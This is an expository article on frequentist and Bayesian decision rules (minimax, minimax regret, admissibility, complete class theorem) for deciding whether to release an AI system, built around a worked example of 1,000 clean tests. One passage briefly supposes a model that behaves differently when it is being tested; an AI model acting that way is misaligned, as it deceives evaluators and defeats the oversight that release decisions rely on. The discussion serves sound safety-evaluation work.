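# How to decide whether an AI system's uncertain risk is acceptable for release: frequentist and Bayesian decision procedures

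## What is being decided when an AI system is considered for release?

Before a developer releases an AI system, someone has to judge whether the harm it might do is acceptable, usually without knowing how much harm that is. They have results from a limited number of tests and the opinions of specialists, but after release the system will handle far more requests than any test contained. Statistical decision theory deals with choices like this, where the best action depends on a fact that the decision maker can learn about only from limited data. Abraham Wald founded the field and published his main works on it between 1939 and 1950.

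Current decision procedures fall into two broad families, frequentist and Bayesian. A frequentist asks how well a decision procedure would perform if testers repeated the same testing many times. A Bayesian starts from stated degrees of belief about how harmful the system is, updates them using the test results, and takes the action that looks best given the updated beliefs. Both need a list of what might be true, a list of possible actions, some data, and a measure of how bad each action would be in each situation.

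### The harm rate

The unknown in a release decision is the harm rate, the probability that one use of the system causes a serious failure. A number for this rate means little until "one use" and "serious failure" are defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of a single interaction causing harm is usually low, but the probability of at least one interaction causing harm over a year is much higher, because the chances accumulate over users and time. For example, at a harm rate of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, the chance of at least one serious failure in 10,000 independent uses is about 86%.

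The count of failures also depends on how the system is tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate reflects the model together with the method of provoking failures, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. A harm rate therefore belongs to a system in a particular use, scored in a particular way. The rest of the theory assumes that these choices have been settled, though they may not be.

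### The worked case

Suppose that testers have run 1,000 independent tests, each one typical of real use, and have seen no serious failure. The developer has two actions, to release the system or to withhold it. (More testing and staged release are further options, but the basic choice is hard enough.)

The decision also depends on the loss, a number for how bad an action is if the harm rate has a given value. Suppose withholding the system has a loss of 1 at every harm rate, since the public goes without the system regardless, and releasing it has a loss equal to the harm rate divided by 0.001. The two losses are equal at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the break-even harm rate. One interpretation is that a single serious failure does as much damage as 1,000 uses do good. A developer who knew the harm rate would release the system if the rate were below 1 in 1,000 and withhold it if the rate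 were higher.

The harm rate could be anything from 0 to 1, but two values are enough to show most of the logic. We call the system good if its harm rate is 0.0002 and bad if it is 0.004.

| | Good system (harm rate 0.0002) | Bad system (harm rate 0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from releasing | 0.2 | 4 |
| Loss from withholding | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failure in 1,000 tests | 0.819 | 0.018 |

The last row is the chance of passing one test raised to the power of 1,000 (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ for the good system and 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ for the bad one). A clean record is therefore about 45 times as probable from a good system as from a bad one. That is strong evidence, but it is not enough to decide whether to release the system, because the two possible mistakes differ in size. Releasing a bad system leads to a loss 3 greater than withholding it, while withholding a good one leads to a loss 0.8 greater than releasing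 it.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) considers a problem of this form, with two actions and two possible states of the world. He points out that if each action is better in one state and nobody knows which state is the true one, it is logically impossible to choose the best action, and one can at most look for a reasonable way to choose. He adds that decision theory works from a list of known unknowns and doesn't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. Applied to an AI release, it therefore leaves out any kind of failure that testers don't know to look for.

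### Decision rules and the risk function

Wald's central idea was to evaluate decision rules rather than single choices. A decision rule is a plan, fixed before anyone sees the data, that assigns an action to every possible test result. With 1,000 tests, there can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 failures, so a rule must assign "release" or "withhold" to each of 1,001 possible results. One rule is "release if no test fails and withhold otherwise". Another is "withhold whatever happens", which makes the testing pointless because the decision ignores the results.

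A rule's risk function is its average loss over repeated data sets, worked out separately for each possible harm rate. For "release if no test fails" and a harm rate *p*, the chance of release is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the average loss is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p*/0.001 + [1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰] × 1.

For the good system, this comes to 0.819 × 0.2 + 0.181 × 1, or about 0.35. The first term covers the cases where testing leads to release, and the second covers those where an unlucky failure prevents it. For the bad system, the same calculation gives about 1.05, slightly more than the loss from withholding it, because about one bad system in 55 is released.

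The word "risk" has several meanings here. In ordinary speech it means the chance of something bad, or the bad thing itself. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI systems, makes the everyday idea more exact by defining AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. Manski notes that many decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, whereas Wald used the word for the mean loss of a decision rule across samples. Risk in *CENTRY*'s sense is therefore a property of an AI system, while Wald's risk function is a property of a decision rule. The risk function can have a modest value even when the system is very dangerous, provided the rule nearly always leads to withholding it.

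"Probability" also has two meanings. It can be a long-run frequency, so that a harm rate of 0.0002 means about 1 use in 5,000 would end in a serious failure if use went on indefinitely. It can also be a degree of belief. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes both in AI evaluation, where sampling statistics use the first and other frameworks use probability to express an assessor's own uncertainty, drawn from tests, models and direct experience. Frequentists and Bayesians can both accept the harm rate as a frequency, but they disagree about statements such as "there is an 80% chance that this system is good". The system either is good or is not, and there is no long run in which it turns out good four times in five. Frequentists therefore assign no probability to the harm rate and study the decision rule instead, while Bayesians accept the 80% as a statement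 of belief.

### Acting on an estimate

A much simpler way to decide is to estimate the harm rate and check whether the estimate is below the threshold. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In their example, an organisation has set a threshold of 0.25 for a process-analysis system. Testing and field data yield an estimated risk score of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the system counts as acceptable for deployment.

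The example omits how much data the 0.18 is based on. If the score were simply the share of trials that failed, 0.18 could mean 9 failures in 50 trials or 180 in 1,000. A system with a true failure rate of 0.25, right at the limit, would have 9 or fewer failures in 50 trials about one time in six, but 180 or fewer in 1,000 trials less than one time in a million. Lee and colleagues do list confidence bounds among the uses of statistical reasoning in the same passage, and in their fuller pattern for threshold decisions they ask developers to carry uncertainty through the calculation, but a hurried reader would still copy the bare comparison of 0.18 with 0.25.

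With serious failures, which are rare, the problem gets worse, because the usual estimate is often exactly zero.

| Tests, all passed | Estimated harm rate | Chance of this record from the good system | Chance of this record from the bad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.819 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.135 | about 4 in a billion billion |

A bad system would pass ten tests in a row 96% of the time, so ten clean tests are almost no evidence that a system is good, whereas ten thousand practically rule out the bad system. The estimated failure rate is zero in both cases, so a decision based only on that estimate would ignore the difference.

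In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) calls this practice as-if optimisation, because one estimates the unknown quantity and then acts as if the estimate were accurate. He grants that it is convenient but objects to the usual defence, that the estimate converges on the truth as the sample grows, because this does not establish how the practice performs with the sample one actually has. He would evaluate it like any other decision rule, by computing its average loss in every state of the world that the decision maker considers possible. For the bad system, the rule "release if the estimate is below 0.001" has an average loss of about 3.9 with 10 tests, almost as much as releasing the system untested, and about 1 with 10,000 tests.

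As-if optimisation can still perform well in some settings. Manski reports a calculation that he and Aleksey Tetenov made for a medical trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments. Picking the treatment with the higher observed success rate fell short of the better treatment by at most 0.01 in average success probability, compared with 0.05 for a conventional significance test. In the worked case, acting on the estimate means releasing only if no test fails. A single failure in 1,000 tests gives an estimate of exactly 0.001, a tie, which counts here as grounds for withholding. This rule performs reasonably well with 1,000 tests, but we need the risk function to see that, because the estimate would also be zero after 10 tests with no failures.

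The same habit is common outside AI. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, describe an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs when a patient's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. They worry that the model behind the prediction may be wrong, in which case a threshold that would be right for the true probability can be wrong for the predicted one.

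An obvious fix is to replace the estimate with a figure that allows for uncertainty. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that an assessor can use an upper bound on the probability of harm, to overstate the risk on purpose, or a lower bound, to avoid needless regulatory requirements. The choice depends on whether overstating or understating the risk would lead to greater losses, which the test data do not show.

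### Where the losses come from

No statistical procedure supplies the loss. In the worked case, the break-even harm rate of 1 in 1,000 rests on a judgement that one serious failure cancels the good done by 1,000 uses. Someone who agrees about every test result but thinks a failure is ten times worse has a break-even harm rate of 1 in 10,000. They would consider even the good system too dangerous to release, because releasing it has a loss of 2 and withholding it has a loss of 1.

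In Manski's division of labour, society specifies what counts as welfare, and researchers specify which states of the world are possible. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certification scheme for AI, similarly argues that acceptable failure rates must be set through public deliberation, not by engineers or by developers certifying their own products. It adds that no major jurisdiction has yet done this. Until one does, the party with most to gain from release will often choose the rates. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, acknowledges that a deployer could pick a loss or a margin that favours approval, and recommends declaring both the loss and the decision rule before reading the results. This prevents a developer from fitting the standard to the results, but not from declaring a lenient standard at the start.

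### Comparing rules

Agreeing on the losses does not determine which rule to use. Four rules for the worked case follow, with the values of their risk functions for each of the two kinds of system.

| Decision rule | Average loss, good system | Average loss, bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| Release if at most one test fails | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Release if no test fails | 0.35 | 1.05 |
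| Always withhold | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each rule in the table does better than the one above it for the bad system and worse for the good one. No rule is best for both, which is normal. Manski quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

Moving from the second rule to the third lowers the figure for a bad system by 0.22 and raises the figure for a good system by 0.13. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each column deserves. Wald's best-known criterion uses only the larger figure in each row, while a Bayesian averages the two, weighting each by the probability that the system is of that kind. Every procedure for deciding on release needs a way to compare rules when each does better at some harm rates and worse at others.

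## What do the worst-case rules, minimax and minimax regret, recommend?

Across the two kinds of system, the four rules just compared have largest average losses of 4.00, 1.27, 1.05 and 1.00. Wald's minimax criterion selects the rule with the smallest, 1.00, which is to withhold the system whatever the tests show. The choice stays the same if we consider every possible harm rate instead of two, or if the developer runs more tests. Minimax regret measures each loss against that of the best action available, and under this criterion the developer would release the system after 1,000 clean tests.

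### Wald's reason for looking at the worst case

Wald first proposed the minimax criterion in 1939. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the period, reports that Wald wanted a method that did not need a prior, meaning a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data. Without a prior, a statistician cannot average a rule's losses over the possible harm rates. Wald thought it reasonable in that case to choose the rule whose largest average loss is smallest. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the same reason and adds that even where a prior exists, the experimenter usually does not know it. This problem arises for a new AI system because nobody has a long series of similar systems with known harm rates from which to calculate how often each harm rate occurs.

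Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, presented the problem as a game in which the statistician chooses a rule and Nature chooses the true state of the world. He later conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. Giocoli calls this defence timid. Wald also had a mathematical reason for his interest, because minimax rules helped him to prove general theorems about decision rules. (Most of them turn out to be optimal for some prior, which he called the least favourable one.)

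### Minimax loss never releases

In the worked case, withholding has a loss of 1 at every harm rate, so the rule "always withhold" has a largest average loss of exactly 1. Any other rule has at least some chance of releasing the system after at least one possible test result, say after *k* failures. If the harm rate *p* is anywhere between 0.001 and 1, there is some chance of seeing exactly *k* failures, however small, and therefore some chance *r* that the rule leads to release. The average loss is then

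*r* × *p*/0.001 + (1 − *r*) × 1 = 1 + *r* × (*p*/0.001 − 1),

which is greater than 1 because *p* is greater than 0.001. So every rule that ever releases has a worse worst case than "always withhold", which is the only minimax rule.

The proof works for any number of tests. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests and releases only if none fails. The average loss is then 0 for a harmless system and never more than about two millionths above 1 for any system. Minimax loss still favours "always withhold", which gives up the whole benefit of a harmless system to avoid that small excess.

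Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. In their problems, a policy maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo. They measure welfare instead of loss, so minimax becomes "maximin", which chooses the rule with the highest worst-case welfare. They show that ignoring all data and keeping the status quo is maximin-optimal if the status quo reaches its lowest welfare in some state where the new policy is no better. No rule can beat the status quo in that state, so no rule can have a better worst case. Their theorem is stated for normally distributed data, but this argument holds without that assumption. The worked case meets the condition because withholding has the same loss in every state.

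Minimax loss favours whichever action has the limited loss, and that can mean releasing new technology. Suppose the new system would replace an older one already in use. Long experience elsewhere has shown that the new system's harm rate is 1 in 1,000, while the older system's rate is unknown. Releasing the replacement has a certain loss of 1. Withholding it has a loss equal to the older system's harm rate divided by 0.001, which could be as much as 1,000. The proof still holds with the two actions swapped, so the minimax rule is to release the replacement even if the older system has just passed 1,000 tests. In the original worked case, the rule favours withholding only because the loss from going without the system is assumed to be the same whatever else is true.

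### Measuring loss from the best action

*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951), a review of Wald's book, defined loss as how much less the chosen action earns than the best action would have earned in the true state. Statisticians now call this regret. Minimax regret means choosing the decision rule whose largest average regret is smallest.

Savage presented the idea as Wald's own, with some justification, because a correct decision always has zero loss in Wald's book. In one of Wald's examples, a buyer decides whether to accept a lot of manufactured goods. Accepting has zero loss if the share of defective items is below a limit, and above the limit the loss rises in proportion to the excess. Rejecting has zero loss above the limit, and below it the loss rises in proportion to the shortfall. With a limit of 0.001 and a slope of 1,000 on both sides, these losses are exactly the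 regrets in the worked case. "Minimax" can therefore mean either criterion, and a reader has to check whether an author gives correct decisions zero loss.

Let *λ* be the harm rate divided by 0.001, which equals both the loss from releasing and the average number of failures in 1,000 tests. Withholding has a regret of 1 − *λ* if *λ* is below 1 and no regret otherwise. Releasing has a regret of *λ* − 1 if *λ* is above 1 and no regret otherwise. For rare, independent failures, the Poisson approximation gives the chance of no failures as e^(−*λ*) and the chance of exactly one as *λ*e^(−*λ*).

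The rule "release if no test fails" can go wrong in two ways:

- If the harm rate is below break-even, an unlucky failure may keep back a system that should have gone out. The average regret is (1 − *λ*)(1 − e^(−*λ*)), which is largest at *λ* = 0.44, where it is 0.20.
- If the harm rate is above break-even, a lucky clean record may let the system through. The average regret is (*λ* − 1)e^(−*λ*), which is largest at *λ* = 2, where it is 0.14.

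The rule's largest regret is the larger of these, 0.20. For "release if at most one test fails", the second kind of mistake, releasing a system that should be withheld, causes the larger regret. Its average regret is (*λ* − 1)(1 + *λ*)e^(−*λ*), which peaks at 0.43 when *λ* = 2.41. "Always withhold" has a regret of 1 if the system is harmless.

| Decision rule | Largest average loss | Largest average regret | Harm rate at which the regret is largest |
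|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| Release if at most one test fails | 1.43 | 0.43 | 0.0024 |
| Release if no test fails | 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| Release if no test fails, and with 15% probability if one does | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.0005 and 0.0021 |
| Always withhold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The fourth rule has the smallest maximum regret. It amounts to following "release if no test fails" 85% of the time and "release if at most one test fails" the other 15%. The stricter rule errs mainly by holding back good systems and the looser one by releasing bad ones, so using the looser rule occasionally gives a lower maximum regret than always using the stricter one. At 15%, the maximum regret from holding back good systems equals the maximum from releasing bad ones, and any other probability would raise one of them.

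*Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pennies to show why randomizing can help. A player who commits to one side can lose every time to an opponent who knows the choice, whereas a player who tosses a coin has an average loss of zero. The paper also gives a method for problems too complicated for the algebra above. The method starts with equal weights on a list of rules, finds the state in which the current mixture does worst, lowers the weight of the rules that do badly there, and repeats. With three rules whose regrets lie between 0 and 1, about 22,000 rounds guarantee a mixture within 0.01 of the best one, provided that each round finds the worst state.

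In the worked case, the coin toss matters little. It reduces the largest regret from 0.20 to 0.18, and it is used only after exactly one failure. After no failures, the decision is to release with or without it. A developer who would be embarrassed to explain a coin toss to the public could leave it out and accept the small increase in the largest regret.

### How the verdict depends on the number of tests

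Unlike minimax loss, minimax regret uses the tests. The table gives the minimax-regret rule for different numbers of tests, with the same break-even harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Tests | Minimax-regret rule | Largest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release with probability 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 10 | Release with probability 3% if no test fails | 0.97 |
| 100 | Release with probability 23% if no test fails | 0.77 |
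| 1,000 | Release if no test fails, and with probability 15% if one does | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | Release if at most nine tests fail, and with probability 15% if ten do | 0.05 |

Someone acting on the estimated harm rate would release after ten clean tests. The largest average regret of doing so is about 35, far higher than that of never releasing. At 1,000 and 10,000 tests, acting on the estimate gives nearly the same rule as minimax regret, so it performs tolerably in the worked case.

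Minimax regret doesn't require a prior, but its recommendation still depends heavily on how bad someone considers a serious failure. If they consider it ten times worse than the table assumes, 1,000 tests have about the same effect as 100 tests in the table, so after a clean record they would release with a probability of only 23%.

The first rows also depend on which harm rates count as possible. With no tests, the probability of release is so low because the harm rate might be 1, in which case releasing has a regret of 999. If everyone agreed beforehand that the rate could not exceed 0.01, the largest regret from releasing would be 9 and the probability of release would be 10%. With 1,000 tests, the limit stops mattering because a system that fails at least one time in 100 has almost no chance of passing every test. The probability of release then depends on harm rates close enough to break-even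 that 1,000 tests may not reveal the difference.

### Manski's case for minimax regret

Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in public policy for two decades. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he considers planners who have no credible subjective probability distribution for the effects of their policies. He says a policy's largest regret measures how far it can fall short of the best choice in any state they consider possible. A policy with a small largest regret is therefore close to optimal in all of those states, which he considers desirable. Maximin instead judges a policy by its worst absolute outcome, even if no other choice could have improved that outcome. He notes that the two criteria agree only in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable outcome is the same in every state. In the worked case, the best achievable loss ranges from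 0 for a harmless system to 1 for a dangerous one, so the criteria differ.

Manski mainly studies a planner who can treat different members of a population differently, as a health service can. Giving everyone the same treatment avoids one kind of error completely but risks a large error of the other kind. Dividing the population limits both. With two treatments, A and B, and no further data to come, he finds that minimax regret gives B to the fraction

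*M*(B) / [*M*(A) + *M*(B)]

of the population. Here *M*(B) is the most by which B could turn out better than A, and *M*(A) is the most by which A could turn out better than B. This is the formula behind the first row of the table above, where release could be better by at most 1 and withholding by at most 999.

The formula is more interesting when further testing would not settle the question. Suppose people use a system differently from testers, so that even after unlimited testing the harm rate in real use could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0014. The maximum regret is then 0.8 for withholding and 0.4 for releasing. Under minimax regret, 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, of potential users would get the system. Under minimax loss nobody would, because the loss from releasing could be as high as 1.4, while the loss from withholding is 1.

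Manski acknowledges the ethical objection that people in the same position should get the same treatment. He replies that they are treated equally before the assignment, since each has the same chance of getting either treatment, but not afterwards. He also points out that dividing a population creates a randomised experiment, so a planner who faces a new group each year can use the results from one group when dividing the next.

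Dividing users limits the damage when a failure mainly hurts the person using the system, as with bad medical advice. But a system that helps someone attack a power grid can harm people who never used it, and a developer who publicly releases a model's weights can't easily limit access to two thirds of users. In these cases the developer is closer to Manski's clinician, who has a single patient and must choose a single treatment. The developer could still toss a weighted coin to decide, but this would limit only the average regret over many imagined tosses. The actual toss would lead to one action, with all of its regret. Staged release recovers some of the benefit of dividing users, though it is a different option with its own losses.

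### More than one answer

Manski's formula applies once the planner knows everything the data can reveal. Montiel Olea and colleagues study the harder case in which the data are also noisy. In their main example, a government wants to know whether a policy would work in its own country and has estimates of its effect elsewhere. It assumes that the effects in any two countries differ by at most a fixed multiple of how dissimilar the countries are. If the largest possible difference in effect between its own country and the most similar one is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, there is essentially one minimax-regret rule, and it requires no coin toss. Above that limit, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules.

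These rules share the same largest regret but can lead to different actions. The paper describes two of them. The first applies the policy to everyone if the estimate from the most similar country is clearly positive, and to no one if it is clearly negative. In between, the fraction of people covered rises linearly with the estimate. The second follows a smooth curve and always leaves some people out. In the paper's example, which uses numbers from an earlier empirical study, the estimate is 19, so the first rule applies the policy to everyone and the second applies it to about 91% of people.

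The paper's theorem shows that these rules sometimes randomise if they use a particular weighted combination of the estimates and favour the policy more as that combination rises. The paper's summary makes the claim for all these rules. Rules that never randomise can come close to the same performance, but only by using irrelevant details of the data in place of a coin toss, so a better result could lead to a worse verdict on the policy. Among the remaining rules, the three economists suggest the one that randomises over the narrowest range of results, which is the straight-line rule.

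None of this affects the worked case, because its tests are typical of real use and enough of them would reveal the harm rate. It would matter to a developer who suspects that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. More tests would reduce the sampling error but not the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use, so the problem would become more like the cases where minimax regret has many answers. Two regulators could then both apply the rule correctly and treat the same system differently.

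### Worlds in which nothing helps

A well-known objection to minimax loss comes from a discussion of AI safety on the forum LessWrong. Steinhardt's (2012) essay *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* recommended frequentist methods to people who need guaranteed performance. A commenter replied that a long enough list of possible worlds includes one where a hostile AI wins whatever anybody does. That world is the worst case for every action, so minimax loss gives no reason to prefer one action to another, even when one of them would let people survive in other worlds. Someone replying in the same thread conceded the point.

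Suppose we add to the worked case a world in which another company's system causes a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000, whether or not this developer releases anything. Every rule then has a largest average loss of 1,000,000, so minimax loss ranks releasing at once, withholding forever and using the test results to decide equally. Montiel Olea and colleagues make the point more formally, writing that when both actions can turn out arbitrarily badly, every rule is typically maximin.

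Minimax regret avoids this problem. In the hopeless world the best action also has a loss of 1,000,000, so every action has a regret of zero, and the largest regrets are still 0.20, 0.43 and 1. A defender of minimax loss could get the same effect by excluding hopeless worlds, but this fix fails if releasing the system makes the catastrophe even one unit worse. The actions would no longer tie in that world, so it would have to be included again, and it alone would determine the decision. Under minimax regret, releasing would have a regret of 1 in that world. That can still affect the choice, but the size of the catastrophe cancels out.

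Minimax regret ignores far-fetched worlds in which the choice makes no difference, but it gives great weight to those in which the choice makes an enormous difference. In a world where only this system could prevent the catastrophe, withholding it has a regret of about 1,000,000, which outweighs every other consideration. If the developer also considers a world in which only withholding the system prevents the catastrophe, and the test results would look the same in both worlds, then by Manski's formula it should release with a probability of one half, and the 1,000 tests are again irrelevant.

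A sensible response is to list only worlds that one can credibly consider possible, as Manski does, but choosing them requires some of the judgement that worst-case rules were supposed to avoid. A Bayesian could give the world-saving system a probability of one in a billion. Someone using minimax regret must either leave it off the list or count it as fully as any other world.

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that anyone who needs guaranteed performance should include that need in how they score outcomes. A Bayesian can do this by giving severe failures more weight. But this doesn't help someone who has no probabilities, and that lack was Wald's reason for looking at the worst case.

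### Options that nobody takes

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954. Regret compares each action with the best one available, so adding an option can change the ranking of the existing options, even if nobody would choose the new one.

This example uses the good and bad systems from the first worked table, without test data or coin tosses. It adds a third option, releasing the system with permission to act without supervision. This option brings large extra benefits (a negative loss) if the system is good and does much greater damage if it is bad.

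| Option | Loss, good system | Loss, bad system | Largest regret without the third option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Withhold | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Release without supervision | −2.5 | 10 | – | 9 |

Minimax regret favours withholding when there are two options, but adding the third changes its recommendation to ordinary release. The developer doesn't choose the third option, which has the largest regret, but its availability greatly increases the regret of withholding a good system. Adding an option cannot cause this kind of reversal under minimax loss or Bayesian expected loss, because each option's worst or expected loss doesn't depend on the other options.

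The reversal is hard to accept in the example, despite two arguments for it, because nothing about the two original options has changed and the new one is a bad idea. The first argument is that if regret measures the distance from the best achievable result, as Manski interprets it, then discovering that more is achievable puts withholding further from the best. The second is that a developer faces one list of options at a time, and it is not obvious that their choice must be consistent with what they would have chosen from another list.

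The objection matters more in practice when the developer writes the list of options. A company that wants to release could propose an ambitious version it does not intend to ship, to make withholding look worse. Under minimax regret, the advance declaration that *agent-risk* recommends would have to cover the options as well as the losses and the decision rule, and a regulator would need the power to remove any option that nobody seriously intends to take.

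## What does admissibility rule out, and does it favour Bayesians?

Minimax loss and minimax regret each rank every decision rule, and they disagree about the worked case. Admissibility is a weaker test that supporters of either criterion can accept. It removes a rule only if another does at least as well at every harm rate and better at some, which leaves no reason to use the first. This test matters to the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians because Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is one that some Bayesian would choose.

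### Dominated rules

One rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher at any harm rate and lower at one or more. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, adds that the rules being compared should be alike in other respects, such as the effort needed to compute them.

With only two kinds of system, each rule's risk function is a pair of numbers. This table adds a fifth rule, a coin toss, to the four already compared.

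| Decision rule | Average loss, good system | Average loss, bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Always withhold | 1 | 1 |
| Release if no test fails | 0.345 | 1.055 |
| Release if at most one test fails | 0.214 | 1.273 |
| Always release | 0.2 | 4 |
| Ignore the tests and toss a fair coin | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The coin toss is inadmissible because "release if no test fails" has a lower average loss for both kinds of system, as does "release if at most one test fails". None of the first four rules dominates another.

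An admissible rule isn't always better than an inadmissible one. "Always withhold" is admissible, but it doesn't dominate the coin toss, because its loss for a good system is 1 and the coin's is 0.6. Rougier warns his students that someone using an inadmissible rule needs to find a rule that dominates it, and that not every admissible rule does.

Sometimes the dominating rule is a mixture of other rules. Suppose a developer ignores the tests and releases with probability 1%, which gives average losses of 0.992 and 1.03. No rule in the table dominates this one, but tossing a fair coin to choose between "always withhold" and "release if no test fails" does, with average losses of about 0.673 and 1.027.

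### The risk set

We can plot each rule as a point, with its average loss for a good system on the horizontal axis and for a bad system on the vertical axis. Choosing between two rules with a weighted coin gives a point on the line segment between them. The set of all achievable points, called the risk set, is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Without any tests, the risk set in the worked case would be the line from (1, 1), always withhold, to (0.2, 4), always release. With 1,000 tests it becomes a polygon with those two points as opposite corners. The coin toss, at (0.6, 2.5), is at the centre, because every rule has an opposite that releases exactly when the rule withholds, and the two lie at equal distances on either side of that point. Unlimited testing would extend the polygon's lower left corner to (0.2, 1), the losses of a developer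 who knew which kind of system they had.

A rule dominates everything above it and to its right, so the admissible rules are those along the lower left edge. Hult's *Lecture 6* describes these rules for problems with two states and two actions. The action depends on whether the ratio of the data's probabilities in the two states exceeds some threshold. In the worked case, a record with no failures is 45 times as probable from a good system as from a bad one, and each failure divides this ratio by about 20. It is still about 2 after one failure, but after two the record is about nine times as probable from a bad system. The admissible rules therefore release the system up to some number of failures and withhold it beyond that, perhaps with a coin toss at the cut-off itself.

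The same is true if the harm rate can be anything from 0 to 1. For any rule that is not a cut-off, there is a cut-off that releases a system with the break-even harm rate just as often. The two rules have the same average loss for that system, but the cut-off releases safer systems more often and more dangerous ones less often, so it dominates the other rule. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, prove a more general result by the same method, for continuous data and for choices such as the dose of a drug.

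Admissibility therefore rules out a rule that releases a system after three failures but withholds it after one. It does not determine where to put the cut-off, because all 1,002 possible cut-offs are admissible, including "release unless all 1,000 tests fail". Schrittesser (2022), in *Nonstandard analysis and statistical decision theory*, calls admissibility "necessary but very insufficient" for optimality and points out that rules that ignore the data are often admissible. In the problems studied by Montiel Olea and colleagues, where even unlimited data would not settle the question, every rule is admissible.

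### The complete class theorem

In Rougier's version of Wald's complete class theorem, if there are finitely many states of the world, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A Bayes rule chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. Rougier also proves that this is the same as choosing the rule with the smallest average loss when each state is weighted by its prior probability.

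The proof for two states uses the risk set. Let *b* be the prior probability that the system is bad, and let *x* and *y* be a rule's average losses for a good and a bad system. The rule's expected loss under the prior is

(1 − *b*)*x* + *by*.

Points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and the line is flatter when *b* is larger. For a given *b*, the Bayes rule lies on the lowest of these lines that touches the polygon. A rule that dominated it would lie on a lower line, where the polygon has no points. So a Bayes rule for a prior between 0 and 1 is admissible.

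The proof of the converse starts with an admissible rule. No point of the polygon lies below and to the left of it. That empty region and the polygon are convex and don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the empty region, which extends without limit downwards and to the left. Its slope therefore corresponds to some value of *b*, and the admissible rule is the Bayes rule for that prior. With more than two states, the same argument works with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a line.

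This sketch has a small gap, because the separating line could be vertical or horizontal, which would make *b* equal to 0 or 1. If the risk set is a polygon, one can tilt the line slightly and keep the same point of contact. This may fail if the risk set has a rounded edge, which can happen when there are infinitely many possible test results. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, therefore state the converse more cautiously, without requiring the prior to give every state a positive probability.

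### Which prior goes with which rule

We can now work out which priors would lead a Bayesian to each rule. Compared with "always withhold", the rule "release if no test fails" lowers the average loss by 0.655 for a good system and raises it by 0.0545 for a bad one. It is therefore better when 0.655(1 − *b*) > 0.0545*b*, which means *b* is below about 92%. Comparing it with "release if at most one test fails" in the same way shows that *b* must also be above about 37%.

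| Bayes rule | Prior probability that the system is bad |
|---|---|
| Always withhold | Above 92% |
| Release if no test fails | 37% to 92% |
| Release if at most one test fails | 2.9% to 37% |
| Release if at most two tests fail | 0.15% to 2.9% |
| Always release | Below about 1 in 10¹³⁰¹ |

The last figure is so small because "always release" means releasing a system even after it has failed all 1,000 tests. (The table leaves out the cut-offs from three failures upwards.)

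"Always withhold" is also the minimax rule. Hult defines a least favourable prior as one that makes the expected loss of the best available rule as large as possible. In the table, that loss is 0.70 at *b* = 50%, 0.91 at 80%, and 1 above 92%. It cannot exceed 1, because a developer can always withhold the system, so every prior above 92% is least favourable. Someone who follows the minimax criterion therefore acts like a Bayesian who was more than 92% sure, before any testing, that the system was bad.

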